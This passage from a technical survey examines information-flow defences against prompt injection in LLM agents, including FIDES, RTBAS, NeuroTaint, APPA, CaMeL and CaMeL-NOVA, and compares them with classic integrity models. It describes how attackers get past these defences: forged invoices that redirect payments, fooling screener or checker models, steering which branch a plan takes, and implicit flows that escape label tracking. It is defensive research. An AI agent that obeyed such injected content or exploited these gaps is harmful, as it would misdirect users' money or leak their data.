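Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues proposed one method in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (2024). As Costa and colleagues describe it, the method looks for a subset of the messages that leads to a response comparable to the one from the full context. It then regenerates the response from that subset alone and gives it the subset's label. For the rent, the user's messages should be enough, so the request can be T. The request for the Acme invoice stays U because the account number and amount appear only in the email.

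Searching through subsets of messages takes a lot of computation because, as Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *RTBAS*, the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of messages. They estimate that a faster version, which searches by security level, still needs 16 to 64 extra model calls for a scheme with four to six levels.

RTBAS replaces the search with a single screening step. A screener marks the parts of the history that matter for the next output, and the system masks the rest. The system then labels the output based on the unmasked parts. If the resulting call still breaks the policy, the system asks the user whether to allow it.

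Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One uses a second language model to identify the relevant parts of the history. The other is a small trained network that uses attention scores, which estimate how much each part of the input affected an output. Commercial models do not expose these scores, so the researchers calculated them by running a small open model on the same text. In a preliminary test on tool calls by Claude, 44% of the passages that a call depended on scored below 0.2 on a scale up to 1. Most irrelevant passages also scored below 0.2, so the score alone does not cleanly separate relevant passages from irrelevant ones.

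Some screening mistakes do limited harm. If the screener discards an injected instruction, the planner never reads it, and if it discards something useful, the agent may fail the task. The weak point is that a model reading untrusted text decides which trusted text the planner sees. An attacker could try to make the screener classify the user's instruction to hold all payments until Friday as irrelevant. The planner would then issue a T-labelled payment request from a context containing only trusted messages. Siddiqui and colleagues' method has a similar weakness if it can drop trusted messages, since untrusted text affects the response it tries to match.

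On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policies and lost less than 2% of utility under attack. These results are much better than those of FIDES, but the comparison is uncertain because RTBAS can ask the user about a doubtful call, whereas FIDES refused such calls in its tests. Screening does not help when the action depends on outside text. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a user asking an agent to look up a recipe online and buy the special ingredients. The agent has to ask the user because the web page must influence the purchase.

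### Judging influence by meaning

NeuroTaint, a system by Cai and colleagues, is designed to detect whether untrusted text actually influenced an action. It examines the record of a run after the run has finished and blocks nothing, much like the audit version of Biba's policy. It is meant to be more precise than a rule that marks everything after an untrusted read as tainted.

NeuroTaint builds a graph of where each piece of content came from, including content that the agent stored in memory and used in a later session. It then checks the arguments of each consequential call for traces of untrusted content. It looks for a unique marker that it added to the source, overlapping wording and similar meaning. It also compares the arguments with short sections of the source, because one hostile paragraph can be hard to detect in a long web page. If these checks find nothing, a language model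 compares the original history with a version that has a neutral placeholder in place of the untrusted content, and judges whether the agent would still have made the call without that content.

Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios. In half of them, an untrusted source actually influenced a sensitive action. NeuroTaint missed 13 of these 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms. Cai and colleagues' version of FIDES missed 92 and raised 106 false alarms.

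The false alarms illustrate over-tainting, but the 92 misses are weak evidence against FIDES's method. Under the conservative rule, a call made after an untrusted read is always labeled U, whatever the model did with the text. Cai and colleagues attribute many of the misses to paraphrase, hidden influence and labels lost between sessions. However, 40 of the misses came from four agent frameworks on which the FIDES baseline flagged nothing, which suggests a problem with how the baseline ran there.

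If a company used NeuroTaint's verdicts to approve payments, its 13 misses would matter more than its 16 false alarms. An attacker could rewrite a message until its similarity score fell below the threshold, and most of the misses involved meaning that had become faint after rewriting or storage. When there are no visible traces, a model decides. That model reads the attacker's text in the original history, so the attacker could include an argument that the agent would have made the call anyway.

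*SafeFlow* (2026), a system for groups of agents, limits this risk by letting a model's explanation supply evidence for a taint but never clear one. An attacker who fools the model can then cause a false alarm or hide a piece of evidence, but cannot remove an existing label. The drawback is that the model can't reduce over-tainting.

### Reading in a disposable branch

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the conservative rule but lets an agent create a temporary copy of its conversation, called a child branch, when it needs to read something untrusted. The child starts with the parent's history and label, and reading untrusted content lowers only the child's label. The system can then discard the child, leaving the parent's label unchanged.

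This resembles using an executor with a separate context, except that the child starts with the parent's context and the system creates the child only when needed. The child also starts with the parent's label, because if it started at the most trusted level, an agent that had already read hostile text could regain trust by copying itself.

If the child answers in ordinary text, the text keeps the child's label, and the parent's label falls when the parent accepts it. To limit what the child can return, the parent can specify the form of the answer before the child reads anything. The form might consist of a ticket number, a severity from a fixed list and a component name from another list. The system checks that the answer matches this form exactly and does not allow free text.

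A child that has read hostile instructions can still return a false value in the right format. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore let whoever deploys the system decide whether a value that passes the format check may become trusted. If the parent asks for an account number in a fixed format, the thief's number will pass. If the deployment trusts every correctly formatted account number, the agent could pay the thief. Otherwise the number stays U, and accepting it lowers the parent's label. The parent can keep its label, and so still pay the rent, only if it discards the child without taking the number.

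Ordinary code calculates the labels and enforces these rules, but a deployment can let a person, a fixed rule or a language model approve individual exceptions. If a model has this role, it becomes a target for the attacker, although it can approve only the kinds of exception that the deployment has allowed in advance. Each approval covers one exact call and does not raise the conversation's label, so an attacker would need a new approval for each further call.

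Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They did not use AgentDojo, because current models resist its standard attacks even without a defence and few of its tasks require further actions after an untrusted read. Across two other benchmarks, no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. On the researchers' own set of 20 long corporate tasks, APPA completed 87% to 91% of runs, depending on the model and the prompt. Two configurations based on FIDES completed 36% to 46%, with attack success rates of 26% to 35%.

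The comparison with FIDES is not very informative, because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies, which did not cover several constraints in the tasks, such as the exact recipient of a message. Removing branching from APPA gave a better measure of its effect. Utility with GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 88% to 56.5%, and attacks still failed. Removing the part of APPA that tells the agent how it could resolve a refusal lowered utility even further, to 35%. The agents in these tests evidently needed help recovering from refusals as well as a way to keep their labels clean.

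### A trusted recipient and an untrusted message

Giving a whole tool result or a whole call one label causes some over-tainting. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a summary of Acme's email and types Bob's address. The address is labeled T and the summary is labeled U. A rule that takes the join of all the arguments' labels refuses the call, even though the user chose both the action and the recipient.

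*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes the agentic reference monitor (ARM), which tracks the origins of individual fields. ARM builds a graph of tool calls, their results and the fields within those results, and each field can have its own level of trust. In one test, a contact record contains a trusted name and an email address supplied by an outsider. ARM, which makes its decision without a language model, blocks a message to that address. A simpler check allows the message because the address appears in the agent's history.

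By default, though, ARM gives a call the lowest trust level among its inputs. Its graph can record that Bob's address is trusted and the summary is not, but the monitor still blocks the message. To allow the message, the policy needs a separate requirement for each argument, like the one Costa and colleagues suggest for `send_message`.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) sets such requirements for every field. A protected field, such as a recipient or a file path, affects what the action does, so untrusted data cannot determine it without an explicit release for that field. An opaque field, such as the body of a message, can carry untrusted text as long as the receiving tool does not act on that text. The decision to call the tool also needs its own authority, separate from the arguments. This covers a gap in ClawMMU, which checks where the arguments came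 from but not why the model made the call.

For the message to Bob, assuming the planner has not read Acme's email, the three approaches give these results:

| Part of the call | Label | FIDES's suggested rule | ARM's default rule | Santos-Grueiro's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to send | T | Must be T | No separate requirement | Needs its own authority |
| Recipient | T | Must be T | Must be trusted | Protected |
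| Body | U | May be U | Must be trusted | Opaque, may be U |
| Result | | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |

Per-argument rules need an accurate record of what influenced each argument. If the model writes the recipient's address after reading a context that mixes trusted and untrusted text, checking the address against a trusted contact list is not enough, because an untrusted email may have influenced which contact the model chose. Santos-Grueiro counts such a choice as untrusted even if every character of the address came from the list. This rule is safe, but under it per-argument checks help only if something like FIDES's variables keeps the untrusted text away from the model that chooses the recipient.

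The message body needs care too. Text that a person reads may be harmless in an email system, but some chat programs run commands that appear in messages. Database queries and code changes also look like text, but they determine what the tool does. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires separate authorisation for the exact effect of such content. If another agent later reads the message to Bob, the text counts as untrusted again.

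The evidence for these designs is limited. Chinaei tested ARM on three hand-built attacks, without a language model running the agent. ARM blocked all three in under a millisecond each, but the test did not measure how many legitimate tasks ARM would also block. Santos-Grueiro ran 720 AgentDojo episodes and 400 coding episodes, and no unauthorised action got past the checks. In the coding episodes, the agent completed 231 tasks safely, about 58%.

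ARM also tracks the influence of refusals. If the monitor blocks an attempt to read a protected file, the agent may learn that the file exists and report this to an attacker in a later message. ARM therefore links each refused call to the next call and blocks that one as well. As written, the rule could create its own form of over-tainting, because the second refusal links to the third call, which the monitor then refuses, and so on. An agent whose payment to Acme was refused might then be unable to look up the account number elsewhere.

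Under strict integrity, a supplier registry could provide Acme's account number but perhaps not the amount due. Per-argument checks could allow the payment to Acme if the call and the recipient were at T and only the amount, taken from the email, was at U. Santos-Grueiro's scheme would probably protect the amount too, because the amount changes the payment's effect. Under a looser policy that protected only the recipient, the agent would pay Acme whatever sum the email stated. A thief could not divert the money but could still make the user overpay, and a dishonest supplier could profit by inflating its bill.

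## Untrusted values that choose between approved actions

An attacker can control a payment without supplying any of its arguments. Suppose a user has saved Acme's account number and says, "Pay Acme £500 if their email says the goods have shipped." CaMeL's planner might write this program:

```python
email = read_email("Acme shipment")
shipped = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Have the goods shipped?", email, output_schema=bool
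)
if shipped:
    send_payment(recipient=SAVED_ACCOUNT, amount=500)
```

The recipient and the amount both come from the user, so both are T, and a policy that checks only arguments allows the payment. But whoever wrote the email decides whether the money is sent, because `shipped` determines which code runs, even though it never appears in an argument. This is an implicit flow. In an explicit flow, the program copies or computes with the value itself, as when an account number goes from an email into `recipient`.

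A tracker can detect this case by labelling the conditions under which each line runs, as SPA does with its pc term. SPA would therefore block the payment even if the goods had shipped.

### The branch that does not run

Labelling conditions is not enough if the tracker follows only the code that runs. In this program, `u` is untrusted and `act()` is a consequential action:

```python
a = True
b = True
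if u:
    a = False
if a:
    b = False
if b:
    act()
```

The action runs exactly when `u` is true, but the tracker never finds an untrusted condition on it:

| | `u` is true | `u` is false |
|---|---|---|
| After `if u` | `a` is False, labelled U | `a` is True, labelled T |
| After `if a` | `b` is True, labelled T | `b` is False, labelled T |
| At `if b` | `act()` runs under a T condition | `act()` does not run |

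When `u` is true, the program skips the line `b = False`, so the tracker never updates the label of `b`, even though `b` kept its old value only because of `u`.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found this gap in CaMeL. In their example, which concerns confidentiality, CaMeL refuses to send an email inside a branch that tests a secret bank balance, but allows the email if the program passes the test through two extra variables. They trace the trick in conventional code to J. S. Fenton's work in 1974 and a later version by Dorothy Denning. An attacker who can only plant text in an email cannot write such a program into CaMeL's plan, so the gap matters mainly when the planner happens to produce such code.

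One established fix stops the program when it tries to change a less restricted variable under a more restricted condition. In the example, the program would stop at `a = False`. Stopping still reveals one bit, because it happens only when `u` is true. A checker that reads the whole plan in advance can avoid this by raising the label of `b` whichever branch runs.

Garby and colleagues found two other gaps in CaMeL. Its interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that retries after a failure, and CaMeL doesn't track information through that loop. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can extract the whole secret one bit at a time. The second gap affects integrity directly, because when a program inserts an untrusted value into fixed text, the result counts as trusted. An account number from an email could therefore lose its U label through formatting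 alone.

### Noninterference and explicit secrecy

Noninterference is the standard property that rules out both explicit and implicit flows. For integrity, write d₁ ≈ d₂ when two starting states agree on everything trusted. A program P satisfies noninterference if

d₁ ≈ d₂ ⟹ P(d₁) ≈ P(d₂).

If an attacker rewrites every untrusted email, the program's trusted results, including its consequential actions, stay the same. Wu and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for f-secure, applied to the probabilities of different sequences of steps.

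The confidentiality version has the same form, but ≈ means that two states agree on everything public. It requires that changing the user's secrets changes nothing an outsider can observe. Neither version implies the other. For example, an agent that pays whoever an email names violates integrity but may leak no secret. An agent that sends a stranger the user's bank balance because the user typed the wrong address violates confidentiality without any untrusted influence.

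For FIDES, Costa and colleagues prove a weaker confidentiality property called explicit secrecy. Suppose a run starting from d₁ makes a particular sequence of tool calls, and let g be the effect of that sequence on stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that, for every d₂ with the same public data,

g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂).

Explicit secrecy is defined by fixing the agent's path and varying the secrets, so it doesn't cover what an outsider could learn from which path the agent took. Suppose an agent emails "yes" when the user's balance is above a limit and "no" otherwise. Each path sends a constant, so the agent satisfies explicit secrecy even though the recipient learns whether the balance is above the limit. The proof also assumes the model is deterministic and excludes leaks through channels such as timing and message length.

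FIDES protects integrity separately, by checking the label of the planner's decision to act. Once the planner has read untrusted text, that label is U (untrusted), whichever path the planner chose. An implicit flow can still pass this check if the deployment's policy accepts a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model as trusted.

Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because full noninterference would make agents much less useful. It would essentially forbid any call that may write public data after any call that may have read a secret. An agent that had opened the user's private calendar could not send an outsider even a thank-you note. The integrity version would be similarly restrictive, since an outsider's email could never determine whether the agent creates a calendar event or pays a bill.

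### One plan for every screen

Agents that operate a computer through its screen rely heavily on conditions, because nearly every step depends on what the screen shows. CaMeL-NOVA ("Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action") is Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL for these agents. Its planner writes one branching program before any component sees a screenshot.

At each stage of the program, a vision model describes the screen. A second model call checks whether the description matches something the planner predicted, such as "a cookie banner is visible". The interpreter then follows the corresponding branch, which might click at coordinates that the vision model supplied.

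Foerster and colleagues compared these plans with CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo and with computer-use plans written without the NOVA instructions:

| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Computer use, without NOVA | Computer use, with NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branch conditions that use only the plan's own values | 79.4% | 7.0% | 9.4% |

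On AgentDojo, most conditions depend on values like loop counters, which an attacker can't influence. In a NOVA plan, about 24 of the 40 branches depend on a model's reading of the screen.

The extra branches make the agent much more capable. Within three attempts, a small open model called UI-TARS completed 35 of 60 tasks with NOVA, but 11 without it. The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of vision model. With GPT-5 planning, three quite different vision models each completed 65% to 68% of these tasks within five attempts.

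CaMeL-NOVA's headline result, that it retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance, depends on allowing five attempts at each task. With five attempts, it completed 62 of the 109 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence, but with one attempt it completed only 31, or 28%. Counting the best of five assumes that there is a way to recognise the successful attempt. The comparison also limited the undefended agent to 15 steps, which reduced its OSWorld score to 37.7%, compared with a published 58.1% at 50 steps.

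The finding that the defence improves small models also calls for caution, because it compares different numbers of attempts. UI-TARS scored 24.4% in one attempt without the defence and 29.0% in three attempts with it. Its score for one attempt with the defence works out to about 22%. The planners, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old, and better ones would probably raise all of these results.

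Foerster and colleagues also adapted FIDES to the same tasks. Its planner chooses one step at a time and cannot see hidden results, so it could not branch on them until they let it see the yes-or-no answers. Each answer passes a little untrusted information to the planner, and enough answers could reveal the whole screen, so they limited each run to 15 screen actions and 70 calls in total, and each hidden value to five uses. On UI-TARS's 60 tasks, this version performed about as well as CaMeL-NOVA within five attempts, but it used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, compared with 1.9 times for CaMeL-NOVA.

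### Steering past the redundancy checks

CaMeL-NOVA's fixed plan is still vulnerable to branch steering. In this attack, someone who controls part of the screen, such as an advertisement or a forum post, makes the vision model report something false, so the interpreter follows a branch that suits the attacker. Foerster and colleagues assume the attacker knows the task and can roughly predict the plan. Routine steps are easy targets because almost every web-browsing plan includes them.

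CaMeL's policies are little help here because a click has no fixed meaning. Foerster and colleagues tested two checks based on redundancy. One has a model compare the vision model's answer with the page's underlying structure. The other adds an independent model that also examines the screenshot.

They attacked these checks in two ways. One attack imitated a routine page element. The structural check flagged a simple version in 6 of 10 runs, and the check with the additional model flagged a more elaborate version in 5 of 10. The checks also raised false alarms on 4 and 3 of 17 harmless tasks, respectively. The other attack altered an image so that the vision model gave a false but plausible answer, and it evaded the stronger check even at a setting that accepted many false alarms.

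These are small tests, but there is reason to expect such failures in general, because the checkers are themselves models and can be fooled by the attacker-controlled content they read. The stronger check also raised token use to 6.6 times that of the undefended agent.

### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, the LLMbda calculus, to close the kinds of gap they found in CaMeL. The agent's whole loop, including retries and any code the model writes, runs inside the language. Every value and every conversation has a label. A program can build a quarantined model by using `fork` to make a temporary copy of a conversation and `clear` to empty it. The quarantined model's answer still carries the label of whatever that model read.

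Their main theorem is a form of noninterference for programs that use a random model and may never finish. Choose an observer who sees only some labels, such as everything trusted. Take two starting points that look the same to this observer, and let μ₁ and μ₂ give the probabilities of the outcomes the observer can see. Ordinary probabilistic noninterference requires μ₁ = μ₂. The theorem guarantees a weaker condition, that some ω satisfies

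μ₁ ≤ ω and μ₂ ≤ ω for every outcome, with Σω ≤ 1.

If both programs always finish, the probabilities in μ₁ and μ₂ each add up to 1, so both equal ω and therefore each other. Otherwise, the statistical distance between them is at most the average of the two programs' probabilities of not finishing. An attacker can therefore influence the trusted results only by affecting whether the program finishes, for instance by triggering a refusal.

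The proof assumes nothing about how well the model behaves or what code it generates. Lean, a proof-checking language, verified the theorem, and the interpreter that calls the model is itself the program that the theorems describe. But the guarantee protects a real agent only under several conditions:

- Developers must label every data source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool.
- The formal model treats all tools and data sources as part of the program. This suits AgentDojo's simulated bank better than a real one.
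- The link between the interpreter and the theory assumes that the model draws each response from a fixed distribution, given the conversation so far.
- The integrity guarantee covers only programs that contain no endorsement. If a program endorses data, only the confidentiality guarantee survives.

The last condition matters for Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues tested, because it uses endorsement. Randori first tests its program on invented data, where error messages are safe to read, until the program works. It then runs the program on the real data. The planner can write endorsements into the program, but only before it sees any real data.

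On AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, the agents completed these shares without attacks:

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0% | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Randori without endorsement | Not tested | 62.5% | 54.2% |
| CaMeL without policy checks | 66.7% | Not tested | 70.8% |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 37.5% | Not tested | 37.5% |

Turning on policy checks roughly halved CaMeL's utility. With so few tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points, so the difference between Randori and CaMeL without checks may be chance. CaMeL's 37.5% with checks probably overstates its utility, because that score is equivalent to six tasks, and Girrens and Wang found that five of the banking tasks pass even if the agent does nothing.

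Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's text with another payment request, as in the example of the forged Acme bill. Without endorsement, Randori blocks the attack but also cannot do the legitimate task.

Most of the security in this test comes from planning before reading, as it did in SPA's tests, so the near-perfect score is weaker evidence for label checks than it seems. With its policy checks turned off, CaMeL still resisted the attack in 617 of the 622 attacked runs that finished. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call or file read that a normal plan for the task would never include.

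### Relative security

Noninterference rules out some disclosures that the user wants. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that sends the user's availability to anyone who asks for a meeting. Under noninterference this is a leak, because what an outsider sees depends on private data.

Dongol proposes comparing the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if an attacker who can tell two possible secrets apart by observing it could also do so by observing the reference agent, possibly after sending it a different message. An injected instruction to send the calendar is harmless by this standard, because a genuine meeting request would have obtained the same information. An injected instruction to include a password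 reset code causes a leak, because no message would make the reference agent send the code.

Dongol published verdicts on 25 small example agents, with proofs checked by the Isabelle/HOL proof assistant. Three of the agents use the dual-LLM design. In the first two, the plan reads the user's private notes and an attacker's email, has the quarantined model write a reply using both, and sends the reply to the attacker.

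- **Without tags**, the agent leaks, because a hijacked quarantined model can copy the notes into the reply.
- **With tags like CaMeL's**, the agent is secure however the quarantined model behaves. The reply counts as private because it was computed from the notes, so the monitor refuses to send it. It refuses an honest reply for the same reason. If the attacker can see the contents of refused messages, the agent leaks again.
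- **With tags and a branch**, the plan sends the attacker 1 or 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public, so the monitor allows them, but a hijacked model can choose its answer according to the notes. The agent leaks through the choice.

The tags in these examples follow data but not conditions, as Dongol says they do in CaMeL's normal mode. CaMeL also has a strict mode, not covered by the proofs, that tags values with the conditions controlling them. The skipped-branch example suggests that strict mode may not be enough if the interpreter updates labels only on the branch it takes.

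The three properties give different verdicts on Dongol's examples:

| Property | Calendar sent to someone who could have requested it | Reset code added | Secret-dependent choice of 1 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Explicit secrecy | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Relative security | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

Relative security seems to match what a user would want in these cases, but it can be too permissive. Suppose a plan lets an outsider guess a PIN and answers "right" or "wrong". An injection that reveals the entire PIN would count as secure, because for any two PINs, some guess would have distinguished them. Dongol defines a stricter version under which this injection is insecure.

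The property also covers only leaks, so it does not rule out an injection that makes the agent pay a thief without revealing a secret. A monitor that blocks every call satisfies it trivially. Dongol proves that any plan is relatively secure if the monitor permanently revokes every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent reads untrusted content. The proof assumes that each injection makes one call and that the attacker sees only the content and order of messages. This rule resembles Biba's low-water mark, and it would similarly stop an agent from replying to an email it has read if an injection could use the reply tool.

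### When steering is a lesser harm

Defenders of fixed plans can reply that steering matters less than ordinary prompt injection, because the attacker can only choose among actions that the planner wrote from the user's request. Foerster and colleagues support part of this argument by ranking what an attacker could achieve against a computer-use agent:

| Attacker's goal | What the plan must already contain | What the attacker must falsify |
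|---|---|---|
| Redirect the agent to a malicious site | A routine step on a page the attacker partly controls | One reading |
| Make the task fail | A step that depends on reading the screen | One reading |
| Transfer money or submit a form | That transfer or submission | At least two consistent readings |
| Steal data | A step that reads data and a later one that sends it | Both steps |
| Run an action absent from the plan | | Impossible |

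Diverting money through the transfer is difficult because the attacker has to falsify both the recipient and the confirmation, and the user must already be logged in. But in the Acme shipment example, the recipient and amount are fixed, and one false "yes" is enough to make the user pay for goods that never left the warehouse.

A fixed plan also gives little protection if it includes too many actions. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to follow the instructions in a file precisely. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's planner sometimes wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, so that the file's text selected the tool. With policy checks off, two attacks succeeded this way. Every action was in the plan, but the attacker had nearly the same freedom as in an ordinary agent.

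Checking every path through a plan before execution can limit which actions an untrusted value can choose between. In the system that Nikolaou and colleagues built, a policy can require that no path sends money using an untrusted recipient or amount, or that every path confirms which computer is affected before disconnecting it. The checker accounts for the possibility that a loop stops or continues after any round. If it finds a path that violates the policy, it gives the planner that path so that the planner can repair the plan. An attacker cannot steer a plan that passes into a forbidden action. But the shipment plan satisfies the rule about recipients and amounts, and the email's author still decides whether Acme gets paid.

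Untrusted content that steers an agent between approved actions does only minor harm when the user would accept any path through the plan. An agent that files messages under "bills" or "reminders" may meet this standard. An agent that either freezes a bank card or dismisses a fraud alert does not, because the user approved both actions but only one is right in a given case, and a thief would gain from the wrong one. A loop that makes one payment for each invoice listed in a model's output also fails the standard. In such plans, the value that determines which actions run, or how many times, needs as much protection as the account number. It has to come from a trusted source, or someone has to endorse it.

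## Endorsing untrusted data

Acme's account number originally comes from outside the system. A supplier registry can provide a trusted copy, but someone had to enter it there, probably from a letter, a phone call or an earlier invoice. If untrusted data could never become trusted, the agent could pay only the suppliers it started with. A useful system therefore needs endorsement, and the hard part is keeping the attacker from influencing the decision to endorse.

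### Clark and Wilson's certified procedures

Ten years after Biba's report, Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, proposed an integrity policy based on how businesses keep their accounts. They divide data into constrained items, which the system protects, and unconstrained items, such as text a user has just typed. Only approved programs, called transformation procedures, may change constrained items. Before a procedure is approved, someone certifies that it always takes the data from one valid state to another. The system then enforces a list of which users may run which procedures on which data.

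A procedure may accept an unconstrained item from outside only if someone has certified that, for every possible value of that item, the procedure makes either a valid change or no change. In practice, the procedure turns the input into constrained data or rejects it. For example, to register Acme, a clerk might type the account number from a letter into a program that checks the number with the bank before storing it.

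Under Biba's strict integrity, no program could both read the untrusted letter and update the trusted registry, so an administrator would have to exempt the program that does both, as Fraser did with LOMAC's trusted programs. Clark and Wilson thought this unrealistic because data entry is one of the most common things a business system does, and they wanted the model to cover it. Their rule still relies on a trusted program, but it specifies what someone must verify about that program.

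Nobody can certify that a language model will handle every possible email correctly, so in an agent the certified procedure has to be ordinary code that checks what the model extracted. The code needs to compare an extracted account number with trusted data as well as check its format, because a thief's account number can also have the correct format.

Clark and Wilson also wanted businesses to divide a transaction among several people, so that no one could commit fraud alone. In their purchasing example, separate steps record the order, the delivery and the invoice, and the business pays only if all three were done properly. An agent could copy this by comparing Acme's emailed invoice with a trusted purchase order and delivery record. Taking the amount from the purchase order would then prevent Acme from inflating its bill. This check suits companies better than households, which rarely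 issue purchase orders.

### How much a typed answer can carry

Some answers are too short to contain an instruction, so a system can endorse them by their type. Costa and colleagues build this into FIDES's labels. When the planner queries the quarantined model, it specifies the type of answer it wants, and the system prevents the model from generating anything else. The label then records the type as well as the integrity level. Types are ordered by how much information they can carry:

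bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string,

where an enum is a choice from a fixed list. A yes-or-no answer about an untrusted email gets the label (U, bool). A policy can let the planner act after reading such an answer, but not after reading untrusted free text.

Suppose the user wants a calendar event created if an email requests a meeting. The planner uses the quarantined model to check for a request and reads only the yes-or-no result. If the result is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the details into a variable, then passes the variable to the calendar tool without reading it. The email's author can trigger the event and choose its details, but cannot give the planner instructions.

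An answer with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits of information:

| Answer | Possible values | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of eight categories | 8 | 3 bits |
| One of 50 approved payees | 50 | 5.6 bits |
| An amount under £10,000, in pence | 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits |
| An eight-digit account number | 100,000,000 | 26.6 bits |
| 100 characters of plain text | 95¹⁰⁰ | 657 bits |

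Costa and colleagues rightly argue that a single yes-or-no answer is unlikely to deliver a prompt injection. But the number of bits in an answer measures how many outcomes an attacker can choose between, not how harmful those outcomes are. In the example of the payment for shipped goods, a false "yes" costs £500, but it would still be one bit if the payment were £50,000.

Repeated questions also add up. If the planner reads k answers with n possible values each, they can carry k log₂ n bits. Twenty-seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2²⁷, or about 134 million, cases, which is enough to specify any eight-digit account number. The type labels do not reflect this, because joining a label with itself changes nothing:

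(U, bool) ⊔ (U, bool) = (U, bool).

The planner's context has the same label whether it contains one such answer or a hundred, so the system has to count answers separately to limit the total. Foerster and colleagues did this by capping the number of calls in each run.

The FIDES results do not show how well endorsement by type works in practice. Costa and colleagues left constrained answers out of the planner they tested because most AgentDojo tasks did not need them.

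### Keeping the attacker out of the decision

Programming language researchers first studied a related problem with secrets. A program sometimes has to release part of a secret, such as whether a password guess was correct, and an attacker might manipulate the program into releasing more. *Robust Declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) introduced a property that rules this out. An attacker who interferes with a robust program learns no more than one who only watches it.

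Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic (2006), in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, added an operation for endorsing data. Their rule is that untrusted data must not determine whether the program reaches the endorsement. The following payment program breaks it:

```python
if email_says_account_changed:
    recipient = endorse(email_account)
else:
    recipient = SAVED_ACCOUNT
send_payment(recipient, 500)
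```

Here the email's author decides whether the account number in the email becomes trusted. The rule only controls who makes that decision, so removing the condition and always endorsing the emailed number would satisfy the rule while making the program even less safe.

Myers and colleagues' definition of endorsement helps with the second question. Their security analysis treats an endorsed expression as if it could return any value, so a designer can test an endorsement by asking whether the program would be acceptable whatever the value was. In their example, a seller lets customers choose which of two pieces of information to buy. An attacker can control the choice, but the seller does not mind which one it is as long as the customer pays. By the same test, endorsing the account number in an email means being willing to pay any account.

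Checking a value before endorsing it narrows the range of values the designer has to accept. *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) describes a service that must not release new data before a certain time. If the service relies on the time stated in each request, a requester can lie and get the data early. A safer version endorses the stated time only after checking that it is in the past. The requester can still make the check pass or fail, but trusted code chooses the check and always runs it. For the invoice, a check against the registry would narrow the range from any account in the world to accounts registered to Acme.

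*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) uses a sealed-bid auction to illustrate another way to abuse an endorsement. Alice and Bob each send a bid to a trusted auctioneer. The labels prevent Bob from reading Alice's bid, but they do not stop him from submitting "Alice's bid plus one" as a computation. If the auctioneer endorses the result, Bob can win at the lowest possible price without learning what Alice offered.

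Cecchetti and colleagues prevent this with a rule they call transparent endorsement, which lets a program endorse data only if whoever provided it could have read it. If there are only two levels each of secrecy and integrity, untrusted data that is secret from the attacker can never become trusted. They call the combination of this rule with robust declassification "nonmalleable information flow". The name comes from nonmalleable encryption, which prevents an attacker from turning one encrypted message into a related one.

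An agent could face the same problem if a user asked it to accept the cheaper of two confidential quotes and a single quarantined model read both. One bidder, Acme, could put an instruction in its email that makes the model report a price for Acme just below its rival's. The number would be in the correct format, and Acme would win the order without having seen the other quote. Transparent endorsement would reject the number because the model produced it from text that Acme could not read. Having the model read each quote in a separate query would avoid the problem.

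*Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) proves that if a program passes the paper's type checker, an attacker who can freely change untrusted data has no advantage over one who can only influence the places where the program endorses data or releases secrets. Reviewers can therefore concentrate on those places. The proof, checked with the Rocq proof assistant, covers a small conventional programming language. An agent could benefit from this kind of guarantee only if its endorsements are in the ordinary code around the model.

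### Endorsing a value for one field

Context-to-Execution Integrity, Santos-Grueiro's system of separate requirements for each field of a tool call, puts endorsement in ordinary code. It uses what Santos-Grueiro calls a typed release, which makes an untrusted value acceptable in one particular field of a call. Suppose a coding agent reads an error log that outsiders can influence and needs the path of the file that failed. The release works like this:

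1. The model proposes a path from the log. The path is still untrusted.
2. Trusted code converts the path to a standard form and checks it against the current state of the repository.
3. If the path passes, the code issues a release that records the value's type, its source, the check it passed and the field it may fill.
4. Before the tool runs, a final gate confirms that the release matches the field and the action.

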